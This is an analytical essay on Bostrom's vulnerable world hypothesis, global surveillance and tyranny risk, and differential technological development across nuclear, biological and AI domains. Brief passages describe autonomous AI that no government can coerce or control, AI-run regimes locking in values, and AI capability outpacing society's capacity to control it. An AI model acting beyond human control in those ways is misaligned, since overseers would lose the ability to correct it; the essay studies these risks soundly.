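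Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

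Bostrom argues that secrecy would have failed. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and other physicists would have found the method anyway. If governments had closed physics departments, the physicists they dismissed would have wondered why. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and paid informers. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order breaks down, and the destruction ends only when nobody can build another bomb.

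The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. According to this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives; many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly.

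Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, but far short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold to mark the point at which a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

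### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Cause of the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | "Safe first strike": whichever country launches its nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming": emissions warm the planet by 15°C or 20°C instead of 3°C |
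| 0 | People who expect a technology to be beneficial set off a disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet |

Whether a weapon creates the first type of vulnerability depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

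A first strike looked unattractive for much of the Cold War because each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear of the other side could have pushed both towards war.

Physicists consider the strangelet disaster extraordinarily unlikely, but physicists sometimes miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, scientists on the first atomic bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

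### From four remedies to two

Bostrom writes that society could, in principle, protect itself by restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively or establishing effective global governance.

He rejects halting all technological development because it is unrealistic and would mean permanent stagnation if it succeeded. But he favours narrower restraints. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. He also supports differential technological development, but thinks it may only delay the danger if destruction remains easier than defence.

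Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes, because a few remaining destroyers would be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose the world has a thousand destroyers, and the number needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Reducing the number of destroyers to 500 helps only if the weapon requires between 500 and 1,000 users, and the chance of that is 10%. With a million destroyers and a range of one to a million, the chance would be 5%.

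More specific measures include secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and better risk assessment. Each helps in some cases, but none would stop someone who can make a weapon from household materials and doesn't mind getting caught.

That leaves policing and global governance. Preventive policing, as Bostrom defines it, is a state's ability to intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. It can't prevent a nuclear first strike, because the attacker is a state. Global governance could prevent one by ordering every country to dismantle its weapons and admit inspectors, but an agreement between governments does not stop a lone bomber. Some dangers would require both. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, so some authority would have to force it to. Bostrom thinks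 the two remedies together would protect against most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep inventing. They would help less against honest mistakes like the strangelet experiment, which even a well-coordinated world would choose to carry out.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is a destroyer whom no punishment would deter. One in a million would be about 8,200 people today. If each of them tried to blow up a city, and each success killed a million people, the police would have to stop about 85% of them to keep the toll below the threshold for devastation. If one success could end civilisation, the police would need to keep the chance of missing each attacker below about one in 160,000 to have a 95% chance of stopping them all.

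To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag uploads video and sound continuously, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways authorities could use such a system.

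He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. He claims only that falling prices may soon make the system affordable, not that it would cost that little now. At $140, he thinks it would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

Policing use has drawbacks besides its expense. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in a thousand each day, officers would have to check 8.2 million false alarms. Bostrom also considers locking people up on weak evidence before they act. He expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would put 820,000 innocent people in prison.

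Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time. He argues that the system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead if somebody posted a simple recipe for mass destruction online. International agreement is also slow. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament.

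He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that somebody only has to switch on. Designers might reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates, and by showing officials only the information they need. Building a system carefully in calm times might also prevent people from building a worse one in a panic.

Bostrom makes no overall judgement on whether surveillance or world government would be desirable. He says almost nothing about the objections because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak. He claims only that possible black balls are another reason for stronger policing and governance, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

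### How enforcement could lead to lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The Totalitarian Threat*, considers whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and stay in power. In excerpts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he starts from the fact that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

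Caplan attributes this to foreign rivals and the problem of succession. A totalitarian regime outlasts its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no outside rivals, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for dictators among the technologies that worry Caplan. The medical advances that make an early launch of superintelligence attractive could also keep a tyrant in office for centuries.

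Together, Bostrom's two remedies would give a future dictator a world without foreign rivals and a record of what everyone does, both of which Hitler and Stalin lacked. Caplan also fears how a world government might arise. Fascists and communists both held that only great sacrifices could overcome a grave danger facing the world, and exaggerated fears of doomsday could serve the same purpose. In a later Econlib post (2008), he quotes his warning to those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity: "unification itself is the greater threat".

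Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. At a steady rate, that is about 0.5% per century. He admits the figure involves guesswork, and says he has never lost sleep over it. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of truly permanent totalitarianism is much lower than 5%, and that some increases in global cooperation are probably worth the danger. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, says that totalitarians could capture institutions that monitor dangerous technology, but that this is not particularly likely.

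How long the tyranny lasts matters greatly. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. Such a regime need not last for millions of years, but it must close off almost all of humanity's potential. If people could still build a good future after the regime fell, Ord would call it a dark age instead. Caplan's thousand-year tyranny might therefore fall short of an existential catastrophe, and so might the devastation that Bostrom wants to prevent.

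In the comments on Econlib, one reader proposed a democratic world federation with constitutional limits on its power. Another objected that politicians already ignore such limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had no other country to flee to. The first replied that a would-be dictator could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. That reply is weak, since dictators have often used domestic enemies as the excuse.

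### Whether AI makes tyranny easier to keep

Ord thought AI might make future regimes far more stable, because it allows automated, detailed monitoring of everything that happens in public. In the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he adds that the internet and encrypted messages help people to resist. Bostrom points out that encryption would not help in the High-tech Panopticon, because the authorities could watch what people typed.

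Recent work supports part of Ord's worry. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that large-scale surveillance now takes far less money and labour, and that the market for the equipment extends well beyond traditionally authoritarian states. A country could therefore acquire much of a Panopticon piece by piece, without ever deciding to build one. Cheap automation also removes an old check on tyrants, who used to need thousands of people to do the watching and could not be sure of their loyalty.

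In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider whether AGI could make institutions stable for extremely long periods. They list foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social changes that favour new values among past sources of instability. AGI might overcome these by keeping an exact record of what the founders wanted, carrying out their intentions and preventing disruption. A regime run by such systems would not need human successors who shared its beliefs.

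Other researchers doubt that AI will help tyrants that much. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that digital surveillance can silence critics and identify opponents in the short run, but question whether rulers can use AI to predict and pre-empt resistance on a large scale. If they are right, the Panopticon would be less useful to a tyrant, but also worse at catching a bomber in time. Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, finds that when a government is bad at extracting data from social and economic life, deeper authoritarianism comes with declining AI technology and lower output. This finding presumably would not apply to a government that had put a camera on every citizen.

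*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rule by coercion, and they cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying. They would also have to deal with growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs to AI. This is not very reassuring, because an AI that no government can control is one of the dangers people want governments to prevent.

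Surveillance is already getting cheaper, but there is no known case of AI helping a totalitarian regime survive its founder's death. Safeguards could still affect the outcome. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a proposal from the University of Oxford, calls for more research into how to preserve privacy, open AI systems' workings to inspection and give users tools to defend themselves. It warns that public-sector AI systems almost never have safeguards switched on by default, which is a poor precedent for the restrained surveillance system that Bostrom hopes for.

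### Hanson's doubts about the danger

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had yet to see a data series that supported the common belief that guns, germs, computer hacking and other tools were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were only about as lethal as AK-47 rifles, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

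This is good evidence against a steady drift towards easy nukes, but little evidence against a sudden discovery. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a graph of lethality per dollar would have looked reassuring until somebody published the method.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme and unlikely scenarios call for more governance, others call for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them. He wants somebody to look for overlooked harms of governance as hard as Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson suggests that a world government might decay, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle the universe. He came to worry most about a competent world government with bad values. Reforms that made the government better at achieving its goals would only make this worse.

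### The defence of liberal institutions

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that even if the urn contains black balls, free societies would cope with them better than a global surveillance state would.

Part of the argument is that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, society should draw many balls at once, because that makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. Suppose the urn holds a hundred balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the black ball has a 50% chance of coming before its antidote. The chance falls to 45% if they draw ten at a time and 25% if they draw fifty.

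The benefit is therefore small unless progress is extremely broad. An antidote also takes time to deploy, so a vaccine invented on the same day as a new pathogen would come too late for many people. Some weapons may have no antidote, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could be among them.

The essay's other argument is that the surveillance state could itself be dangerous. States have caused the disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. To protect humanity from black balls, a global state would first have to keep itself in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including antidotes. It would also want dangerous technology for itself, such as AI for surveillance and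 possibly nuclear weapons. Even if it remained benign, it might fail to use its powers well, just as many governments could end their fossil fuel subsidies but choose not to.

This history is a strong argument against giving any government unchecked power, but a weaker one against world government in particular, because the Mongol conquests were the kind of war that a world government is supposed to prevent. The essay also treats the Panopticon as Bostrom's recommendation, although he withholds judgement on it.

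The two sides are fairly close on immediate policy. The essay concedes that moderately stronger international policing of the riskiest technologies might do some good. Bostrom suggests starting with measures such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than let people buy their own synthesis machines. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do if such measures are not enough.

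### Mapping the dangers first

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random. Engineers develop new technologies from existing ones, in steps they can explain, so researchers should be able to map which inventions lead to which, like the technology trees in strategy games. He thinks this work should come before anyone resorts to a Panopticon, because with a good enough map, governments could steer research away from the black balls instead of watching everybody.

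Ćirković mentions patent analysis and expert surveys as possible methods, and admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off. The map would probably be least reliable for distant consequences. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, nobody who worked on early quantum mechanics could have known that it might lead to a nuclear war. An accurate map would also be dangerous, because people who wanted to cause destruction could use it to choose which technologies to pursue. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way. Governments might have to keep the most useful parts of the map secret, and citizens would then find it hard to judge whether the resulting restrictions were justified.

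Ćirković also proposes studying the people who might want to destroy civilisation, since their number is not fixed. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If the effect is real, heavy surveillance could create more would-be destroyers, which would seem to justify still heavier surveillance.

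A character in a novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković calls for more research. The size of the effect would also matter. By the same reasoning as before, doubling the number of destroyers might raise the overall risk by only about a tenth. But if a single success could end civilisation, the police would have to halve the share of plotters they missed to keep the risk from rising. Ćirković offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's remedies, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

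### Comparing the two risks

A society that is considering such an apparatus has to compare the chance of devastation without it and the chance of permanent abuse with it. Write p for the chance that some invention devastates civilisation if there is no apparatus, and e for the share of that risk the apparatus would remove. Write q for the extra chance of permanent tyranny that it would create, and w for how bad the devastation would be relative to permanent tyranny. If the two risks are independent, the apparatus does more good than harm when

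q < (e × p × w) / (1 − (1 − e) × p × w)

The table shows the highest value of q that would be acceptable.

| Chance of devastation without the apparatus | Removes half the risk, both outcomes equally bad | Removes 90%, both equally bad | Removes 90%, devastation a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% | 4.5% |

The last column matters because a world that had lost 15% of its people could probably rebuild, whereas people under a permanent tyranny could not free themselves. Someone could reasonably accept the Panopticon to prevent extinction but reject it as protection against the devastation Bostrom defines. The formula also leaves out the daily burden of living under surveillance, even if nobody abuses it, and the benefit of less crime.

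The cumulative chance of abuse grows with time. If the apparatus has a 0.1% chance each year of coming under the control of a permanent tyranny, the cumulative chance is about 5% over fifty years and 39% over five hundred. The apparatus is therefore much easier to justify as a stopgap until an antidote arrives than as protection against a weapon that has no antidote. Even a stopgap might be hard to dismantle, because the officials who ran it would have the means to protect their positions.

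As a rough guide, if the apparatus made a thousand-year world tyranny ten times as likely, the risk would rise from Caplan's estimate of 0.5% per century to 5%. Assuming tyranny and devastation are equally bad, an apparatus that removed 90% of the risk of devastation would then be worth having only if that risk exceeded about 5% per century.

Nobody has a good estimate of either risk. No invention has devastated civilisation in the 81 years since the first atomic bomb, but that record is statistically compatible with an annual risk anywhere from close to zero to 3.7%, and the higher figure would make devastation almost certain within a century. In any case, the main concern is inventions that nobody has made yet, and Bostrom gives no probability that the urn contains a black ball.

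The evidence on tyranny is just as thin. There has never been a world government, and the few totalitarian regimes in history all had foreign rivals. Caplan's 5% estimate covers tyranny from any cause, so it does not show how much a surveillance system would add to the risk. That would depend on who controlled the system and how easily others could stop them, and nobody has designed such a system yet.

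The benefit and the danger are also hard to separate. A system that missed fewer than one bomber in 160,000 would probably find almost every dissident as well, so the better it worked, the harder it would be to overthrow whoever controlled it. Bostrom thinks clever design and cryptography might make surveillance both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but he doesn't say how likely this is. Narrower measures, such as monitoring the companies that make DNA, largely avoid the problem because they would be of little use to a dictator.

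## The case for changing the order of inventions

A society that can't stop a dangerous technology, and doesn't want to watch everyone who might misuse it, may still be able to develop protection against it first. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed this under the name differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

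Bostrom thought that if a technology would make a lot of money and needed no rare materials or large factories, somebody would probably develop it even if it were banned. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders have less control over whether a technology is developed than over how fast it arrives, and they can sometimes influence which technology arrives first. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

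### Why order matters

Bostrom later conjectured that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on the history and prospects of steering technology, discusses this as the "technology completion conjecture". Even if it is true, the order of inventions can decide whether humanity survives them. The danger is greatest between the arrival of a harmful technology and the arrival of its protection. If that gap lasts G years, the hazard rate during it is h, and the protection is complete, the chance of catastrophe is

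1 − e^(−hG)

The table assumes that the dangerous technology would normally arrive in 20 years and the protection against it in 30. With a hazard of 1% a year, that ten-year gap carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Shortening the gap to two years lowers the chance to 2.0%, even though both worlds end up with the same technologies.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Chance of catastrophe |
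|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 20 | year 30 | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Danger delayed by eight years | year 28 | year 30 | 2 years | 2.0% |
| Protection brought forward by eight years | year 20 | year 22 | 2 years | 2.0% |
| Both twice as fast | year 10 | year 15 | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Only the danger twice as fast | year 10 | year 30 | 20 years | 18.1% |

Uniform acceleration helps here, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would predict, but less than closing most of the gap directly.

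Protection is seldom complete. If it removed only 90% of the hazard, the chance of catastrophe in the century after the danger arrived would be 17% with a ten-year gap and 11% with a two-year gap. The gap lasts until people use the protection, which can be long after its invention. Hendrycks and colleagues note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that operators of power grids and similar systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades.

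Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the peoples of the Americas.

### Safety, defence and substitutes

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapts Bostrom's principle for research funders, regulators and companies. It calls a technology risk-increasing if it does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe, and describes three ways other technologies can reduce that risk.

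Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Examples are carbon capture at power stations that burn fossil fuels and the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sandberg notes that the American military resented these locks, took years to use them properly and may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often do little.

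Defensive technologies protect people from a dangerous technology without changing it. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption in use today, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to deploy resistant encryption before such computers exist. Sandberg considers this a clear example of the principle.

Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments have doubled. At that rate, a tenfold increase in total shipments cuts the price roughly in half, so governments that paid for expensive early panels helped make later ones cheap. Sandbrink and colleagues take low-emission energy as evidence that deliberate steering can work. Substitutes have drawbacks too. *The low‐carbon risk society* lists twelve trade-offs between risks for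 each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving renovation.

### When steering is feasible

Steering the order of inventions requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. According to Sandberg, prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists knew long before the first atomic bomb that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, and harder for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects.

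Early research in a neglected field tends to produce the largest gains, so a modest grant there may make protection available years sooner. Sandberg borrows three conditions under which technology is likely to fix a problem: it acts directly on the cause, people can agree whether it has worked, and researchers are improving an existing method. A new vaccine made with a proven method meets all three.

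Speeding up protection is usually easier than delaying a danger because one willing funder is enough, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten funders each have only a 20% chance of recognising the value of a new vaccine, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it. Delay requires every capable developer to hold back. Sandbrink and colleagues, as quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a reader's notes on their paper, accept that delay may be difficult unless one developer, or a few who coordinate, lead the field. Researchers also welcome new funding and resist cuts, although Sandberg expects a fight wherever money for one field has to come from another.

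In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as locks are worth having on a house even though they won't stop a determined burglar. In the gap example, a ban that held for only eight years would do as much good as developing the protection eight years earlier.

### Defensive accelerationism

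Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, brought a version of the principle to a much larger audience with his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised or differential. *Beyond Defensive Technology* says that he puts more emphasis than Bostrom on speeding up defence and less on slowing down offence.

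Buterin also cares who will control a technology. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that both sides in the AI debate have too many plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He therefore wants to speed up technologies that spread power as well as defensive ones. He differs here from Bostrom, whose 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance.

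Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), reported progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and good results from Community Notes, a system of user-written corrections on the social network X. The programme for *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a discussion between Buterin, Robin Hanson and the economist Eli Dourado, adds decentralised AI, physical resilience, and technology for the brain and for longer life. The British start-up investor Entrepreneur First runs a similarly named programme, def/acc.

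Buterin would also slow some development down. ChainCatcher (2025) reports that he wants to make AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. He also proposes a "soft pause" mechanism in industrial-scale hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. Somebody would have to control that mechanism, which is a problem for a movement that distrusts concentrated power.

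### Laser enrichment and secret weapons programmes

Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* explains that developers expect laser plants to be smaller and cheaper than today's centrifuge plants and to use less electricity. The same qualities might attract a country that wanted a secret weapons programme. Slakey and Cohen, a physicist and an economist, calculated that, even on generous assumptions, the technology would save the average American household at most 45 cents a month. WISE International quotes their view that the risks are "simply not worth the benefits".

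The danger may be smaller than it looks, because laser plants would still need the same uranium compound as other enrichment plants. CSIS's *SILEX* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors the facilities that supply it. But an older article in The National Interest, *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, quotes the agency admitting that its experience with laser enrichment was "very limited". Following Bostrom's principle would mean training inspectors and improving detection first, and letting the plants spread later, if at all.

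*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help countries hide weapons programmes and technologies that expose them. It scores both on one index, with concealment starting at 20 and detection at 50. Commercial AI and manufacturing raise concealment smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in jumps, which in the past have usually followed a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The chance of catching a country depends on the difference between the two scores.

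The model assumes about one secret attempt every twenty years, unless poor detection leads more countries to try. The percentages below are the chances of at least one undetected programme within ten years. In the "ordinary" columns, detection improves by 9 points in two steps, in years 3 and 7. In the "large" columns, it improves by 32 points in three steps, starting in year 1, and detection methods also become more accurate.

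| Concealment doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary, with temptation | Large, with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | close to 0 |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog find that when concealment is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. In their fastest case, though, detection cannot keep up however much governments invest, and they recommend export controls, limits on access to AI models, and efforts to reduce the desire for nuclear weapons. Protective technology may therefore not arrive first unless someone also slows the dangerous technology.

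Even the best result in the table may not last. Under the model's formula, concealment in the slowest case would overtake the upgraded detectors about four months after the ten years ended, unless governments improved the detectors again. Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to compare policies rather than a forecast, and several of its settings are guesses.

### Engineered diseases

In biotechnology, Sandberg would speed up the detection of biological hazards, the development and delivery of vaccines, and better screening of orders for custom DNA. For research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, Sandberg would try to have a vaccine against the whole class of pathogen involved, along with proper containment.

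Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, health authorities who notice an outbreak twenty days sooner face 1/32 as many cases when they respond.

Defenders still start at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developing a cure for an engineered disease is slow and complicated, while the disease spreads by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is a reason to favour protections that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. For airborne diseases, these include clean indoor air and good protective equipment, but not conventional vaccines.

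### The order of AI and everything else

Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies also included superintelligence. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that superintelligence could help with other dangers if it came first. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe on arrival, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is 10% if superintelligence comes first and 19% if nanotechnology does. But nanotechnology first can be the safer order if safety researchers use the extra time to make superintelligence less dangerous. If superintelligence would carry a 30% risk now and 15% after nanotechnology, the total risk is 30% with superintelligence first and 23.5% with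 nanotechnology first.

Nielsen finds it striking that Bostrom listed superintelligence as protective, since he suspects few people would today. He adds that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that people's lists of protective technologies depend on the danger in the news, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. Yet he has gradually come to think it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop defences.

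Within AI research, the principle means advancing safety methods faster than capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers what happens as AI systems do more of the research. Automation could speed up both kinds of work, but safety may benefit less because it is harder to measure. Laws and institutions may not speed up at all.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a useful distinction about what to measure. Consequential changes in AI may reach the public faster than society can assess them, but this does not prove that safeguards are falling behind, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. The gap widens only if

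dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

where C_AI stands for the capability of AI systems and C_control for society's capacity to control them. Anyone who wanted to steer AI by this rule would need a common scale for the two, and researchers have not agreed on one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with controlling technology. Early in a technology's development, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg concludes that the people affected by a technology seldom know about it when they could influence it most.

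*Differential technology development* (2022) partly answers this dilemma, suggesting in its abstract that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. A government that cannot remove an entrenched technology can still add protections or pay for a substitute. Engineers added seat belts and airbags long after cars were common, and solar power became competitive after more than a century of burning coal. The dilemma is therefore less severe for protection than for bans.

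That answer is convincing for technologies that do repeated, limited harm, as cars do, but not for one that could cause an existential catastrophe. Waiting may also make the remedy harder to find. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes how to include this in a model of gradual deployment, by making the harms harder to mitigate as use of the technology grows.

When people can't recover from a first mistake with a technology, changing the order of inventions to avoid the danger has to rely on foresight. This is most realistic when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with quantum computers, which could break widely used encryption because of the way they compute.

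### Dual use and mistaken labels

Many protective technologies can also do harm. A tool that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that what matters most in such cases is whether defenders can use a technology before its harmful uses spread. One response is to give defenders access first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sharing dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

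Funders can also choose the safer of two protective projects. Sandberg's example is vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals. They might control disease cheaply at its source, but the viruses that carry them pose biosecurity risks, so he suggests delivering the vaccine in other ways.

It is often hard to tell which side a technology will favour. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

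Nielsen has found that well-informed people disagree about present technologies too. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a leading power might also attack because it expected its rivals to acquire such defences soon. Brain–computer interfaces, which Buterin's movement promotes, might help people keep up with AI, but companies and governments might also use them to influence users. *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that defensive technologies make the status quo harder to change, which is not always good.

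Sandberg replies that unreliable judgement is still better than none, because some cases are clear. Hardly anyone doubts that solar power is broadly good or that a new long-lived poison is broadly bad. He also thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about its overall consequences.

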